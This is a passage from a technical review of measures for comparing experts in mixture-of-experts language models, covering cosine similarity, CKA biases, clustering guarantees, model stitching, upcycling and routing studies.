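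Cosine similarity removes this dependence on length, but averaging it over tokens counts every token equally, including those where both outputs are small. Suppose two experts have identical outputs of length 0.1 on 99 tokens and opposite outputs of length 10 on one token. Their average cosine is 0.98. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* instead adds up the dot products over all tokens before dividing by the outputs' overall size. This pooled score is −0.98 for the same pair. It better reflects the effect on the layer, but a single token can determine it.

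The cosine and CKA are different measures, and the cosine can be 0 when CKA is 1, as in the worked example. Zhang and colleagues describe the cosine as CKA computed on a single sample, but CKA is undefined for a single sample because subtracting the average leaves only zeros. They also report that the mean squared gap worked well for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Why CKA can be too high

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. They showed that when outputs have more dimensions than there are data points, a score can't be meaningful if every invertible linear transformation leaves it unchanged. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave CKA unchanged. It also matched the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which several earlier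 scores failed to do. This makes it a sensible choice for finding experts that respond to the same features but write in different directions.

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two centred tables of similarities. The tables can match because both networks learned the same thing or because both received the same inputs. If two sentences have similar input vectors, most networks will give them fairly similar outputs.

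*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* shows how large this effect can be. Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two effectively random networks by adding a lot of random noise to the weights of an image network, using different noise each time. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it scored only 0.95.

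To correct the score, they made a similar table for the raw inputs and subtracted from each network's table the part that could be predicted from the input table. This lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. In a larger test, they compared a network trained on one image collection with each of 50 networks trained on another, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above random pairs. In the third and fourth blocks of layers, none of the 50 did with ordinary CKA, and all of them did with the corrected score. Neither score could separate these pairs from random pairs in later blocks.

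The problem probably affects experts too, because all the experts in a layer receive the same vectors and each expert is a shallow network, where Cui and colleagues expect the inputs to have the most influence. The scores above 0.7 that Zhang and colleagues found in Mixtral's first layer are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for experts with randomised weights on the same text. Zhang and colleagues got similar results from two ways of calculating the tables, but both used the same inputs. Since those inputs affect every pair, the ranking of pairs may still be useful even if all the scores are too high.

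A small sample can also raise CKA. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Mixtral's outputs, random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Any two tables of similarities between such vectors therefore look almost the same, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For 32 inputs, two sets of unrelated random outputs would have a CKA of about 0.99. Real outputs vary in far fewer directions, which reduces the bias. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses ways to correct this bias. Zhang and colleagues' scores came from 32 text samples, and their bias would be much smaller if each token had its own row than if each sample had one.

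The printed formula also lacks the square root in the denominator, so an expert compared with itself would score 1/HSIC(K, K) instead of 1. The omission is probably a misprint, but it adds to the uncertainty about what a score of 0.7 means.

### Why CKA can be too low

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the data points can make two otherwise identical sets of outputs look unrelated. Start with two copies of a set of outputs, centred on zero. In one copy, move all but a fraction ρ of the outputs by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, CKA approaches

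[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) × √D

Here ρ is at most one half, m is the average of the outputs that stay in place, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of the original outputs. D is the effective number of directions in which those outputs vary.

Because CKA subtracts the average output, moving all the outputs except one has the same effect as moving that one in the opposite direction, so the theorem also covers a single token with an extreme output. With 10,000 tokens, one outlier whose original length was typical, and an effective dimension of 100, the limit of CKA is about 0.001, which means two experts could give the same outputs on 9,999 tokens and still have a CKA near zero.

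Extreme tokens can also make CKA too high. Davari and colleagues cite work showing that a few dominant data points caused the high CKA between the later layers of some large networks. They also cite evidence that removing directions with little variance barely changes CKA, even if it makes the network's information much harder to extract. This matters for experts because a feature that appears on few tokens may contribute little variance but still be important when it appears.

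Two experts can also have a low CKA because they express the same features at different strengths. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that even an exact match between two networks' essential features doesn't guarantee a high CKA, because the networks may scale or duplicate those features differently. For example, let a and b be independent features, each equal to +1 or −1. One expert outputs (10a, b) and the other outputs (a, 10b). They read the same features and write them in the same directions, but their CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

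Unrelated noise has a similar effect. If a set of outputs on P inputs has k dimensions, adding enough independent noise to a copy lowers the CKA between the copy and the original to at most roughly √(k/P), according to a derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025). With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.1. An expert that contains another expert's features along with many of its own could therefore look unrelated to it.

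CKA also causes a problem for clustering. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Davari and colleagues note that CKA doesn't guarantee this. A chain of similar pairs may therefore connect two experts that have little in common.

### All tokens or only routed tokens

Most comparisons run every expert on every token in the calibration set. In normal use, a Qwen3-30B-A3B expert processes only about one token in 16. If the router chose eight of the 128 experts at random for each token, both experts in a given pair would process 0.3% of tokens, exactly one would process 12%, and neither would process 88%.

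The score can therefore depend mostly on what two experts would do with text they never receive. Suppose they give identical outputs on that 88% and perpendicular outputs everywhere else. Their average cosine is 0.88, even though they disagree on every token that either of them receives. With the pattern reversed, either expert could replace the other perfectly, but the average is only 0.12.

Training adjusts an expert only on the tokens it receives, so its outputs on other tokens are a by-product of that training. In an upcycled model, two experts may give similar outputs on tokens neither received in training because those outputs have changed little from the original dense network's.

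Averaging each expert's outputs over only its own tokens would create a different problem, because identical experts could look different. Suppose two experts both compute (1, x), and the router sends one of them the tokens with x = +1 and the other those with x = −1. Their average outputs are then (1, 1) and (1, −1). Zhang and colleagues give every expert the same inputs to avoid this kind of confusion.

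Another option is to run both experts on the same tokens, but give more weight to tokens that the router sends to either of them:

D(i, j) = E[(gᵢ + gⱼ) ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²] / E[gᵢ + gⱼ]

Tokens that neither expert receives have gate values of zero, so they don't affect the score. The score tests whether each expert could replace the other, including on tokens it doesn't normally process. Using only tokens that both experts receive would avoid unfamiliar inputs, but with random routing, a sample of 65,536 tokens would leave only about 225 for each Qwen3 pair.

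Using all tokens has advantages too. It keeps the score independent of the router, as Chen and colleagues wanted, and gives plenty of data on rarely used experts. If a method also merges the router's rows, as Zhang and colleagues' does, the new expert may receive tokens that none of the originals did. But the tokens the experts actually process still matter more than the 88%.

The type of text used for calibration also matters. *Pruning and Distilling* selected eight experts per layer from Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a criterion that combines each expert's importance with how much its outputs differ from those of the others. Calibrating on a quarter as much text changed about 8% of the selections, while switching from Wikipedia to code changed about 30%. Collecting more of the same text therefore wouldn't reveal how much the similarities depend on the subject. Calibrating on mathematics or on a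 mix of benchmark questions changed about a quarter of the selections but raised the final model's accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.6 points, respectively.

### Large components that experts have in common

If every expert in a layer adds roughly the same large vector, all pairs will have a high cosine, whatever else they do. Suppose each output is a common part c plus an individual part u, with the individual parts perpendicular to c and to each other. The cosine between any two experts is then

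‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²)

If the common part is three times as long as the individual parts, every pair scores 0.9. This might explain why Lo and colleagues found that Grok-1's experts had highly similar outputs even though their weights were almost unrelated.

CKA subtracts each expert's average output, so it removes any part the experts' outputs share that is the same on every token, but not a shared response that varies from token to token. Experts may well have such a response, since Huang and colleagues found that the strongest directions in different experts' weights are similar and that nearly every token activates them.

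Subtracting the average output of all the experts on each token before comparing them can remove a shared response that varies between tokens. If the experts' individual parts are unrelated, the baseline for the cosine is then no longer zero but its new expected value, −1/(N − 1) for N experts, or about −0.14 for Mixtral's eight. The mean squared gap doesn't require this step, because subtracting one expert's output from the other's already cancels the common part.

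A few very large dimensions can distort cosines in a similar way. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four older language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) and calculated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99%.

A dimension with large values that barely vary raises every cosine but has little effect on which pairs look most alike. To test whether the large dimensions also affected the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and recalculated the cosines. The new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the originals after they removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, and 23% after they removed three from GPT-2's last layer. Which pairs looked most alike therefore depended almost entirely on one to three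 dimensions.

Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine didn't have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

This evidence is indirect, because the study compared different tokens' vectors within dense models, not different experts' outputs for the same token. But the same check is easy to run on experts by removing the few largest dimensions and seeing whether the same pairs still look similar. Standardising, however, gives dimensions that hardly matter the same weight as the rest.

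### When clustering finds real groups

Even a reliable score doesn't guarantee that the experts form distinct groups. The theorem in *Pruning and Distilling* defines the distance between two experts as 1 minus their pooled cosine, and assumes that the true groups satisfy

largest distance within any group < smallest distance between any two groups

Under this condition, average-linkage clustering recovers the groups exactly. The average distance between two parts of the same group is at most the largest distance within a group, and the average distance between parts of different groups is at least the smallest distance between groups. The algorithm therefore merges only clusters from the same group until every group is complete.

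The condition is hard to meet. If experts A and B are 0.1 apart, B and C are also 0.1 apart, and A and C are 0.2 apart, no division into two groups satisfies it. The clustering must also stop at the right number of groups. Engineers usually choose the number of groups to fit a memory limit, and if it is smaller than the true number, the clustering has to merge experts that belong in different groups.

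Chen and colleagues' linkage experiment tests indirectly whether experts form well-separated groups. Complete linkage produced a far worse model than single or average linkage, so it must have grouped the experts differently. If every distance within a group had been smaller than every distance between groups, all three rules would have found the same groups, and merging would have produced the same model each time. So in at least some layers of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, the experts did not form 45 groups this well separated, when measured by the distance between average outputs.

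The paper also proves a version of the theorem for distances estimated from a sample of text. The number of tokens that guarantees success depends on the gap γ between the two sides of the condition. For a 95% chance of recovering the groups with 128 experts and outputs of length 1, the formula requires about 62,000 tokens if γ is 0.5 and about 1.5 million if it is 0.1. HC-SMoE's 65,536 tokens would be enough for a gap of 0.5 but not for 0.1.

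These are worst-case figures, so fewer tokens may be enough in practice. But the formula assumes that tokens are independent, and neighbouring words in a text are not. It is also very sensitive to outliers. If the longest possible output is ten times the typical length, the requirement for γ = 0.5 rises to nearly three trillion tokens, which makes the guarantee useless.

Even correctly grouped experts may not merge well. The paper proves that the single replacement for a group with the lowest weighted squared error is a weighted average of the experts' outputs. In the worked example, with equal weights, that average is (1, 0), so even the best merge by this measure erases the feature that both experts read.

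The paper's experiments don't provide a strong test of output clustering. The paper converted Qwen3-30B-A3B into dense models, combining five ways of grouping experts with seven ways of selecting them. Accuracy averaged 39.6% with output clustering and 40.1% when experts were assigned to groups in turn, regardless of similarity. But many of these models kept only eight experts for eight groups, so the grouping made no difference. With 16 experts, the choice of grouping changed perplexity by up to a factor of three before retraining, and retraining removed most of that difference.

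## Whether equal outputs require equal features

Even if two experts compute the same function, output scores can't show whether they rely on related features. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies to support their use of output similarity, but both studies compared hidden units in whole image classifiers rather than experts that share a layer and a router.

### The two studies that HC-SMoE cites

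Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained the same image classifier four times from different random starting weights. The four networks classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of test images correctly. The researchers recorded how strongly each unit responded to those images, then matched it with the most correlated unit in the same layer of another network.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no counterpart above 0.5 correlation |
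|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

A unit may lack a counterpart because the two networks divide the same information differently. For example, one network might use six units to represent faces while another uses five. To allow for this, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from a few units in the other. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict a first-layer unit and 2.5 to predict a second-layer unit. In the later layers the map predicted poorly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the features differed or the map had trained badly.

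They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the particular units that span them. This gives some support to a loose reading of "related features", at least in early layers, but little support to the idea that matching outputs imply matching neurons, since most units in the middle layers had no close counterpart. The networks also had equal accuracy rather than equal outputs, and equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes.

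The other study, *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (Stoica, Bolya and colleagues, 2023), merged networks that had learned different tasks. Its method pools the hidden features of two networks, pairs the most correlated ones and averages each pair. The two features in a pair can come from different networks or from the same one.

In one test, each network had learned five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The merged network classified 79.1% of images correctly across all ten classes, compared with 87.4% for running both networks side by side and 58.4% for a merge that paired units only across the networks. In a harder test, each network had learned 200 ImageNet classes. Merging all 50 layers scored 8.6% and merging just the first ten scored 60.9%, compared with 63.3% for running both networks.

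These results show that averaging correlated features can preserve what networks do, mainly in early layers. Some of ZipIt's success also came from redundancy inside each network. On CIFAR-100, it worked best when more than 80% of the merges could combine features from the same network.

HC-SMoE relies on the assumption that experts with similar outputs have similar features. ZipIt measures the correlation between hidden features directly, which HC-SMoE does not do. Chen and colleagues did adapt ZipIt to experts, but found it slow and less effective.

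### Features that coincide in the sample

Two experts can produce similar outputs on the calibration text while detecting different features, if those features occur together there. Suppose one expert detects whether a token is inside a LaTeX formula, and another detects whether a backslash appears among the last few tokens. Both output the same unit vector when their feature is present and zero otherwise.

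LaTeX commands begin with a backslash, so the mathematics feature and the backslash feature might always activate together in a sample of mathematics papers. They sometimes activate separately in a mixture of forum posts and computer manuals, because simple formulas have no backslashes and Windows file paths have many.

| | Mathematics papers | Posts and manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with both features | 30% | 10% |
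| Tokens with only the formula feature | 0% | 20% |
| Tokens with only the backslash feature | 0% | 20% |
| Tokens with neither | 70% | 50% |
| Mean-output distance | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared gap | 0 | 0.4 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.002 |

The two experts give identical outputs on every token of the mathematics papers, so no score based on outputs could distinguish them there. They disagree on 40% of tokens in the other sample, but HC-SMoE's mean-output distance does not detect even this difference, because each expert is still active on 30% of tokens.

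Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, created a similar situation with real networks. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, such as red for 0. They trained one network on images where only the digit's shape predicted the label, and another on images where only the colour did. Both networks were over 98% accurate when shape and colour matched, so they must have agreed on at least 96% of those images. With random colours, we would expect them to agree only about 10% of the time.

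### The same direction for different reasons

Two experts can also produce the same output in response to different triggers. Herbst and colleagues found an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX. If a second expert closed them in computer code, both would push the model towards a closing brace. HC-SMoE would give them a distance of zero if they were active equally often, even if they were never active on the same token. A token-by-token comparison would show the difference, because one expert would output almost nothing while the other was active.

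Whether these experts capture related features depends on how broadly we describe a feature. Both could respond to any unclosed brace, or one could respond to unclosed braces in LaTeX and the other to unclosed braces in code. They write in the same direction either way, but in the second case, a researcher who gave the second expert the first one's label would wrongly predict when it is active.

### The same function through different neurons

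Two experts can have different neurons even if their outputs agree on every possible input. For example, suppose two experts have two neurons each and, for simplicity, no Swish function or gating. The first expert's neurons compute x₁ and x₂, which it outputs unchanged. The second expert's neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Half the sum of these two values is x₁, and half their difference is x₂, so the second expert can produce the same output. For the input (3, 1), the first expert's neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and the second's have 4 and 2, but both experts output (3, 1).

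In general, if a linear network multiplies its input by W₁ and then W₂, we can insert any invertible matrix Q without changing the result:

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the hidden representations that two-layer linear networks can use for a task. In one example, where the network had to place items in a hierarchy, they found weights that produced correct outputs while the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

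They also proved that some conditions remove much of this freedom. If the weights have the smallest possible sum of squares, the training data alone determines how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer, though the individual neurons can still differ by a rotation. Tolerating noise in the weights also requires task-specific representations, but tolerating noise in the inputs or generalising well does not.

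These proofs give the assumption some support, because developers usually penalise large weights during training. Real experts also have less freedom than linear networks, because the Swish function and the multiplication that follows it mean that most choices of Q would change the function the expert computes. If two real experts agreed on every possible input, that would be fairly good evidence that their neurons matched, but merging studies only find approximate agreement on a sample of text.

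In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes next-word predictors. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, an invertible linear map relates their final internal vectors, provided that the vectors vary in every available direction. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee such a map.

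Nielsen and colleagues' proof uses two models that give the highest probability to the same answer for each input but arrange the possible answers differently in their internal space. As a result, the models rank the other answers differently. As both models become more certain, the probability of those other answers falls towards zero, and so does the usual measure of the difference between the models' outputs, but their internal vectors remain just as different. Nielsen and colleagues also found classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that performed similarly but had quite different representations.

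The theorem covers a model's final vectors rather than the neurons inside an expert, so it applies here only by analogy. Still, it suggests that small differences in output may contain much of the evidence about how two networks work internally. Two models must have similar representations if their outputs are close enough on a stricter measure, which compares log probabilities and so gives unlikely answers more weight.

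### What model stitching can show

Researchers have tried to get closer to the internals by testing whether parts of two networks are interchangeable. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender A, to the later layers of another, the receiver B. A small trainable layer s connects them:

output = B_late(s(A_early(x)))

Training changes only s. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver, the two networks count as compatible at that point. Many researchers have taken compatibility as a sign that both networks represent similar information.

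Smith and colleagues showed that this conclusion can be badly wrong. The table gives some of their results, including one failed attempt.

| Sender | Receiver | Position of the join | Stitched accuracy | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of plain colours | Classifier of grey digits | Every position tested | 100% | 99.0% |
| Clusters of random noise | ImageNet classifier | Before the third block | 96.6% | 76.1% |
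| ImageNet classifier, on ten classes | Birdsong classifier | Before the final layer | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Classifier trained to ignore texture | ImageNet classifier | Before the final layer | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Random noise contains no features of the world, so shared features can't explain why stitching it works. Smith and colleagues think stitching works when the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, because the connecting layer can then map each cluster to any class. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around each cluster. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on.

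Most measures of expert similarity avoid this problem because they compare outputs directly, without a trained layer that could relabel clusters. The noise results are therefore a reason for caution about tests that train a connection between experts, not about high cosine similarity between their outputs. The coloured-digit result is more relevant to merging because those two networks agreed without stitching.

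*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts the criticism but tries to repair the method. It argues that standard stitching fails to account for which input changes each network ignores. For instance, a network that classifies by colour should respond the same way when the digit changes. It adds that matching only the final outputs can be too lenient, while matching activations at the join can be too strict, because later layers may ignore some of the differences. It instead trains the stitched network to reproduce the receiver's activations from the join up to the receiver's second-to-last layer.

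The opposite inference, from similar representations to compatible functions, has better theoretical support. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures, can bound the error after stitching. Similar representations should therefore stitch well, but successful stitching doesn't imply that the representations are similar.

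### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that give the same output on essentially every input. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture. Both produce a skull, and the two pictures look identical. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The second has the same architecture, but Kumar and colleagues started it from random weights and trained it to copy the first network's picture using gradient descent, the standard training method.

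Pictures of each neuron's activations were very different in the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the later layers, and different neurons handled the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network had no clear symmetry until its output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the whole image.

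One objection is that the trained network might contain the same features in a rotated form, as in the example with sums and differences. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking at the main directions of variation in each layer and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised.

This is a clear case of equal outputs without equal features, and testing more inputs wouldn't have revealed the difference. But the networks are tiny, and one was evolved while the other was trained by gradient descent. Experts in the same layer are all trained by gradient descent, so we should expect them to differ less than these two networks do.

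Kumar and colleagues also suspect that conventional training splits single concepts into several disconnected mechanisms, each used in a different context. If this happens in mixture-of-experts models, two experts could each have a separate version of the same skill. They would have similar outputs but few matching neurons, which would fit what Lo and colleagues found in Grok-1.

### Why shared training may lead to shared features

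Supporters of the assumption can reply that most of these examples are contrived. Networks trained on the same data may learn the same features because those features are useful. Smith and colleagues discuss two versions of this idea. The "Anna Karenina" hypothesis holds that all successful models learn roughly the same internal representations, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Smith and colleagues don't rule out such convergence, but they deny that successful stitching is evidence for it.

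Other evidence supports the reply. Li, Yosinski and colleagues found a reasonably close counterpart for 83% of first-layer units, even though the networks had different starting weights. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. Experts in the same layer also have more in common than separate networks do, because they take input from the same running state and their outputs feed the same later layers.

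However, the experts don't learn from the same data, because the router sends them different tokens. Training also optimizes only the layer's total output, so there is little pressure for a second expert to learn a feature that the first already supplies on the same tokens. The reply is therefore most convincing for common features that every expert encounters, such as basic syntax, and weaker for rare ones. Li, Yosinski and colleagues likewise suspected that many of the units without counterparts represented rare features that networks don't always learn.

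### Experts that began as copies

Upcycled experts can be alike without having converged, because they start as copies of one dense network, with the same neurons in the same order. If training changes the copies only modestly, the similarity of their outputs may be a good guide to how similar their features are. This may not hold for experts that started from random weights.

Neuron order is a good test of common ancestry. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo and colleagues matched neurons and used Kendall's τ to measure how much of the original order survived. Kendall's τ is 1 if the orders before and after matching are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.75 in Mixtral, which means that about 88% of neuron pairs kept their relative order, and almost exactly zero in DeepSeek-MoE and Grok-1.

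Experts with separate random starting weights would not be expected to line up like this. This result and the experts' resemblance to Mistral 7B make it very likely that Mixtral's experts had a common starting point. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, also think upcycling probably explains why Mixtral's experts specialise so little.

Even in Mixtral, more similar weights don't always produce more similar outputs. The experts' weights are more similar to Mistral's than to each other's, but their outputs are more similar to each other's than to Mistral's. This may be partly because the two models' earlier layers pass on different inputs.

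Many of the best-known merging results come from models with this kind of history.

| Model | How the experts began | Merging studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Upcycled from Qwen-1.8B | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | Upcycled from a dense model | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Undisclosed, very probably upcycled | Chen and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Li, Zhu and colleagues |
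| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | Random weights | Zhang and colleagues |

The developers' model card for Qwen1.5-MoE, reproduced in PaddleNLP's *Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B*, confirms that its experts came from a dense network but doesn't explain how the developers made 60 small experts from it. An unofficial script on Hugging Face divides the dense network's neurons into partitions and builds the experts from them, though its writer calls the attempt "probably too naive". If Qwen's developers did something similar, only experts from the same partition would have started with matching neurons.

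Inherited neurons could explain why Chen and colleagues got equally good results on Qwen whether or not they matched the neurons before averaging. But Liu's Jacobian measurements suggest that the experts kept little of what they inherited. If even a fifth of Qwen's expert pairs had been as closely aligned as Mixtral's average pair, and the rest unrelated, the average across all pairs would have been at least 0.007, but Liu found at most 0.001. Either training erased most of the common structure, or Liu's method, which Liu doesn't fully explain, failed to detect it.

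Qwen1.5-MoE's experts also specialise unusually little. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the most important neurons for nine kinds of text in six models. They looked for experts with more than their share of the neurons important to only one kind of text. In Qwen1.5-MoE, these experts' share of routed tokens was only 3.7 percentage points higher on that kind of text than on others, compared with 13.5 to 26.0 points in the other five models.

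One upcycled model isn't enough to show that upcycling caused this, because the six models differ in other ways. But if Qwen1.5-MoE's experts are unusually alike, its merging results probably make experts in other models seem more interchangeable than they are. Zhang and colleagues' difficulty in shrinking DeepSeek-MoE also suggests that experts in other models are less interchangeable, although DeepSeek-MoE's shared experts may have contributed to that difficulty.

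## What routing patterns show about shared features

Routing records might show which features make an expert respond, which output scores can't do. They are also easy to collect, because a model computes its router scores anyway. If two experts respond to the same feature, tokens with that feature should reach both of them. But this test works only if the router's choices depend on features that the experts use, and if experts that receive the same tokens process them similarly. There is good evidence that routing depends partly on meaning, but much less evidence for the second condition.

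### Whether related tokens reach the same experts

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether a change of meaning changes the routing. One experiment used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word had the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as when a person carries camping gear and sound carries over water. The researchers asked each model to define the word in context and counted the experts that it used for both sentences. The other experiment replaced one word in a sentence. In a sentence about a "glorious" show, for example, the substitutes included "splendid", which means much the same, and "notable", which doesn't.

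Two sentences will have some experts in common by chance. If a layer has N experts and the router picks k of them at random for each sentence, the two sets share k²/N experts on average. When the sets actually share o experts, the corrected score is

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical sets. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, so two random sets would share 0.25 experts on average, and sharing four would score 0.48.

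Olson and colleagues tested six models, two each from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. In both experiments, overlap was significantly higher in all six models when the meaning stayed the same. But the difference was small, roughly 0.06 or less. In DeepSeek-R1, 0.06 is about half an expert out of eight. The difference was usually largest in the middle layers and in the larger models.

The substitution experiment is the better evidence. Sentences that use a word in the same sense probably also have similar topics and grammar, and either could affect the routing. The substitution experiment removes most of this problem by keeping the rest of the sentence fixed.

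Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that handle particular kinds of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and found a candidate feature that was active on words such as "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", which they interpret as a sign of uncertainty. Expert 136 was among the five most common experts for eight of the ten words they list for this feature. But it was among the top five for all ten words listed for a different feature, which was active on "UUID", "formatted" and "rejected". Expert 136 may simply process many tokens, so its frequent use on uncertain words is weak evidence that it specialises in uncertainty.

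In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found much stronger patterns in their own model. They calculated the share of tokens from each kind of text that reached each expert, which would be 12.5% for every expert if routing were even. One expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from a collection of scientific papers. The shares were much more even for general web text, and in Mixtral they were close to even for every kind of text.

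They also recorded which expert had the highest router score for each occurrence of a word. One expert in layer 7 ranked first every time for "Sunday", "Christmas" and "rugby". Others specialised in place names, religious terms and family members. In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word just read. Two experts could therefore receive the same tokens because those tokens have similar continuations, even if the tokens have little else in common.

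Translations allow a stricter test because they keep the meaning but change nearly all the words. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues ran parallel texts in English and 12 other languages through four models. They averaged the routing weights over each sentence and measured how much this average differed from the English version's. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the difference was large in the first and last layers and much smaller in between. The other three models showed the same general pattern, although in OLMoE, a model trained mainly on English, it was clear only for languages such as French and Chinese.

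The models also had higher reading-comprehension accuracy in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between accuracy and routing distance from English was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. With 12 languages, a correlation of −0.5 isn't clearly different from zero.

These averages suggest that the middle layers route by something more general than the specific words used. They cover whole sentences, though, so they can't show that a word and its translation reach the same expert.

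Bandarkar and colleagues then tested whether the shared experts were useful. They identified experts that were much more active on English mathematics problems than on general text, and raised those experts' router scores while the model solved problems in other languages. Average accuracy over ten languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE, and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. The largest gain was in Swahili, where gpt-oss-20b rose from 52.4% to 62.0%, but its score in Chinese fell by 2.8 points. On medical questions, average gains were 0.7 to 1.0 points.

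The researchers chose the experts and tuned the strength of the change separately for each model, which may have inflated the gains. Still, the experiment suggests that some experts were useful for Swahili mathematics even though the router had been underusing them. Two experts could therefore be capable of the same work even if the router sends them quite different tokens.

### When unrelated tokens reach the same experts

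Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing reflects how a model arranges its internal vectors, and that this arrangement need not match human topics. They start from the fact that the router is a single matrix. For two tokens with vectors x and x′, the router's scores differ by W_r(x − x′), so

‖W_r x − W_r x′‖ ≤ ‖W_r‖ ‖x − x′‖

where ‖W_r‖ is the most by which the router can stretch any vector. Two tokens with nearly the same vector must therefore get nearly the same scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this bound that focuses on the main directions in which tokens vary.

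Tokens with similar scores don't necessarily have similar vectors. Two tokens can be very different and still get identical scores if they differ only in directions that don't affect the router's scores. In the paper's measurements of five models, tokens with similar vectors always had similar scores, but tokens with different vectors sometimes did too. These results support the abstract's claim that similar vectors are sufficient for similar use of experts, but not its claim that they are necessary.

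This is consistent with Olson and colleagues' results, because a token's vector contains information about its meaning. But it means two tokens may reach the same expert for reasons unrelated to any feature a person would recognise.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared how three mixture-of-experts models routed 60 different models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different models had only about 60% of these experts in common, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model. The way a model writes apparently affects routing about as much as the problem it is solving. But the solutions were all fairly similar texts, so the experiment doesn't show that broad subject has no effect on routing.

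Routing can also change when a model moves from reading a prompt to writing an answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts. To test the extent of this overlap, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. The model's loss on prompts about four subjects rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially once the text included answers. Two experts might therefore seem to handle the same tokens in prompts but not in generated text.

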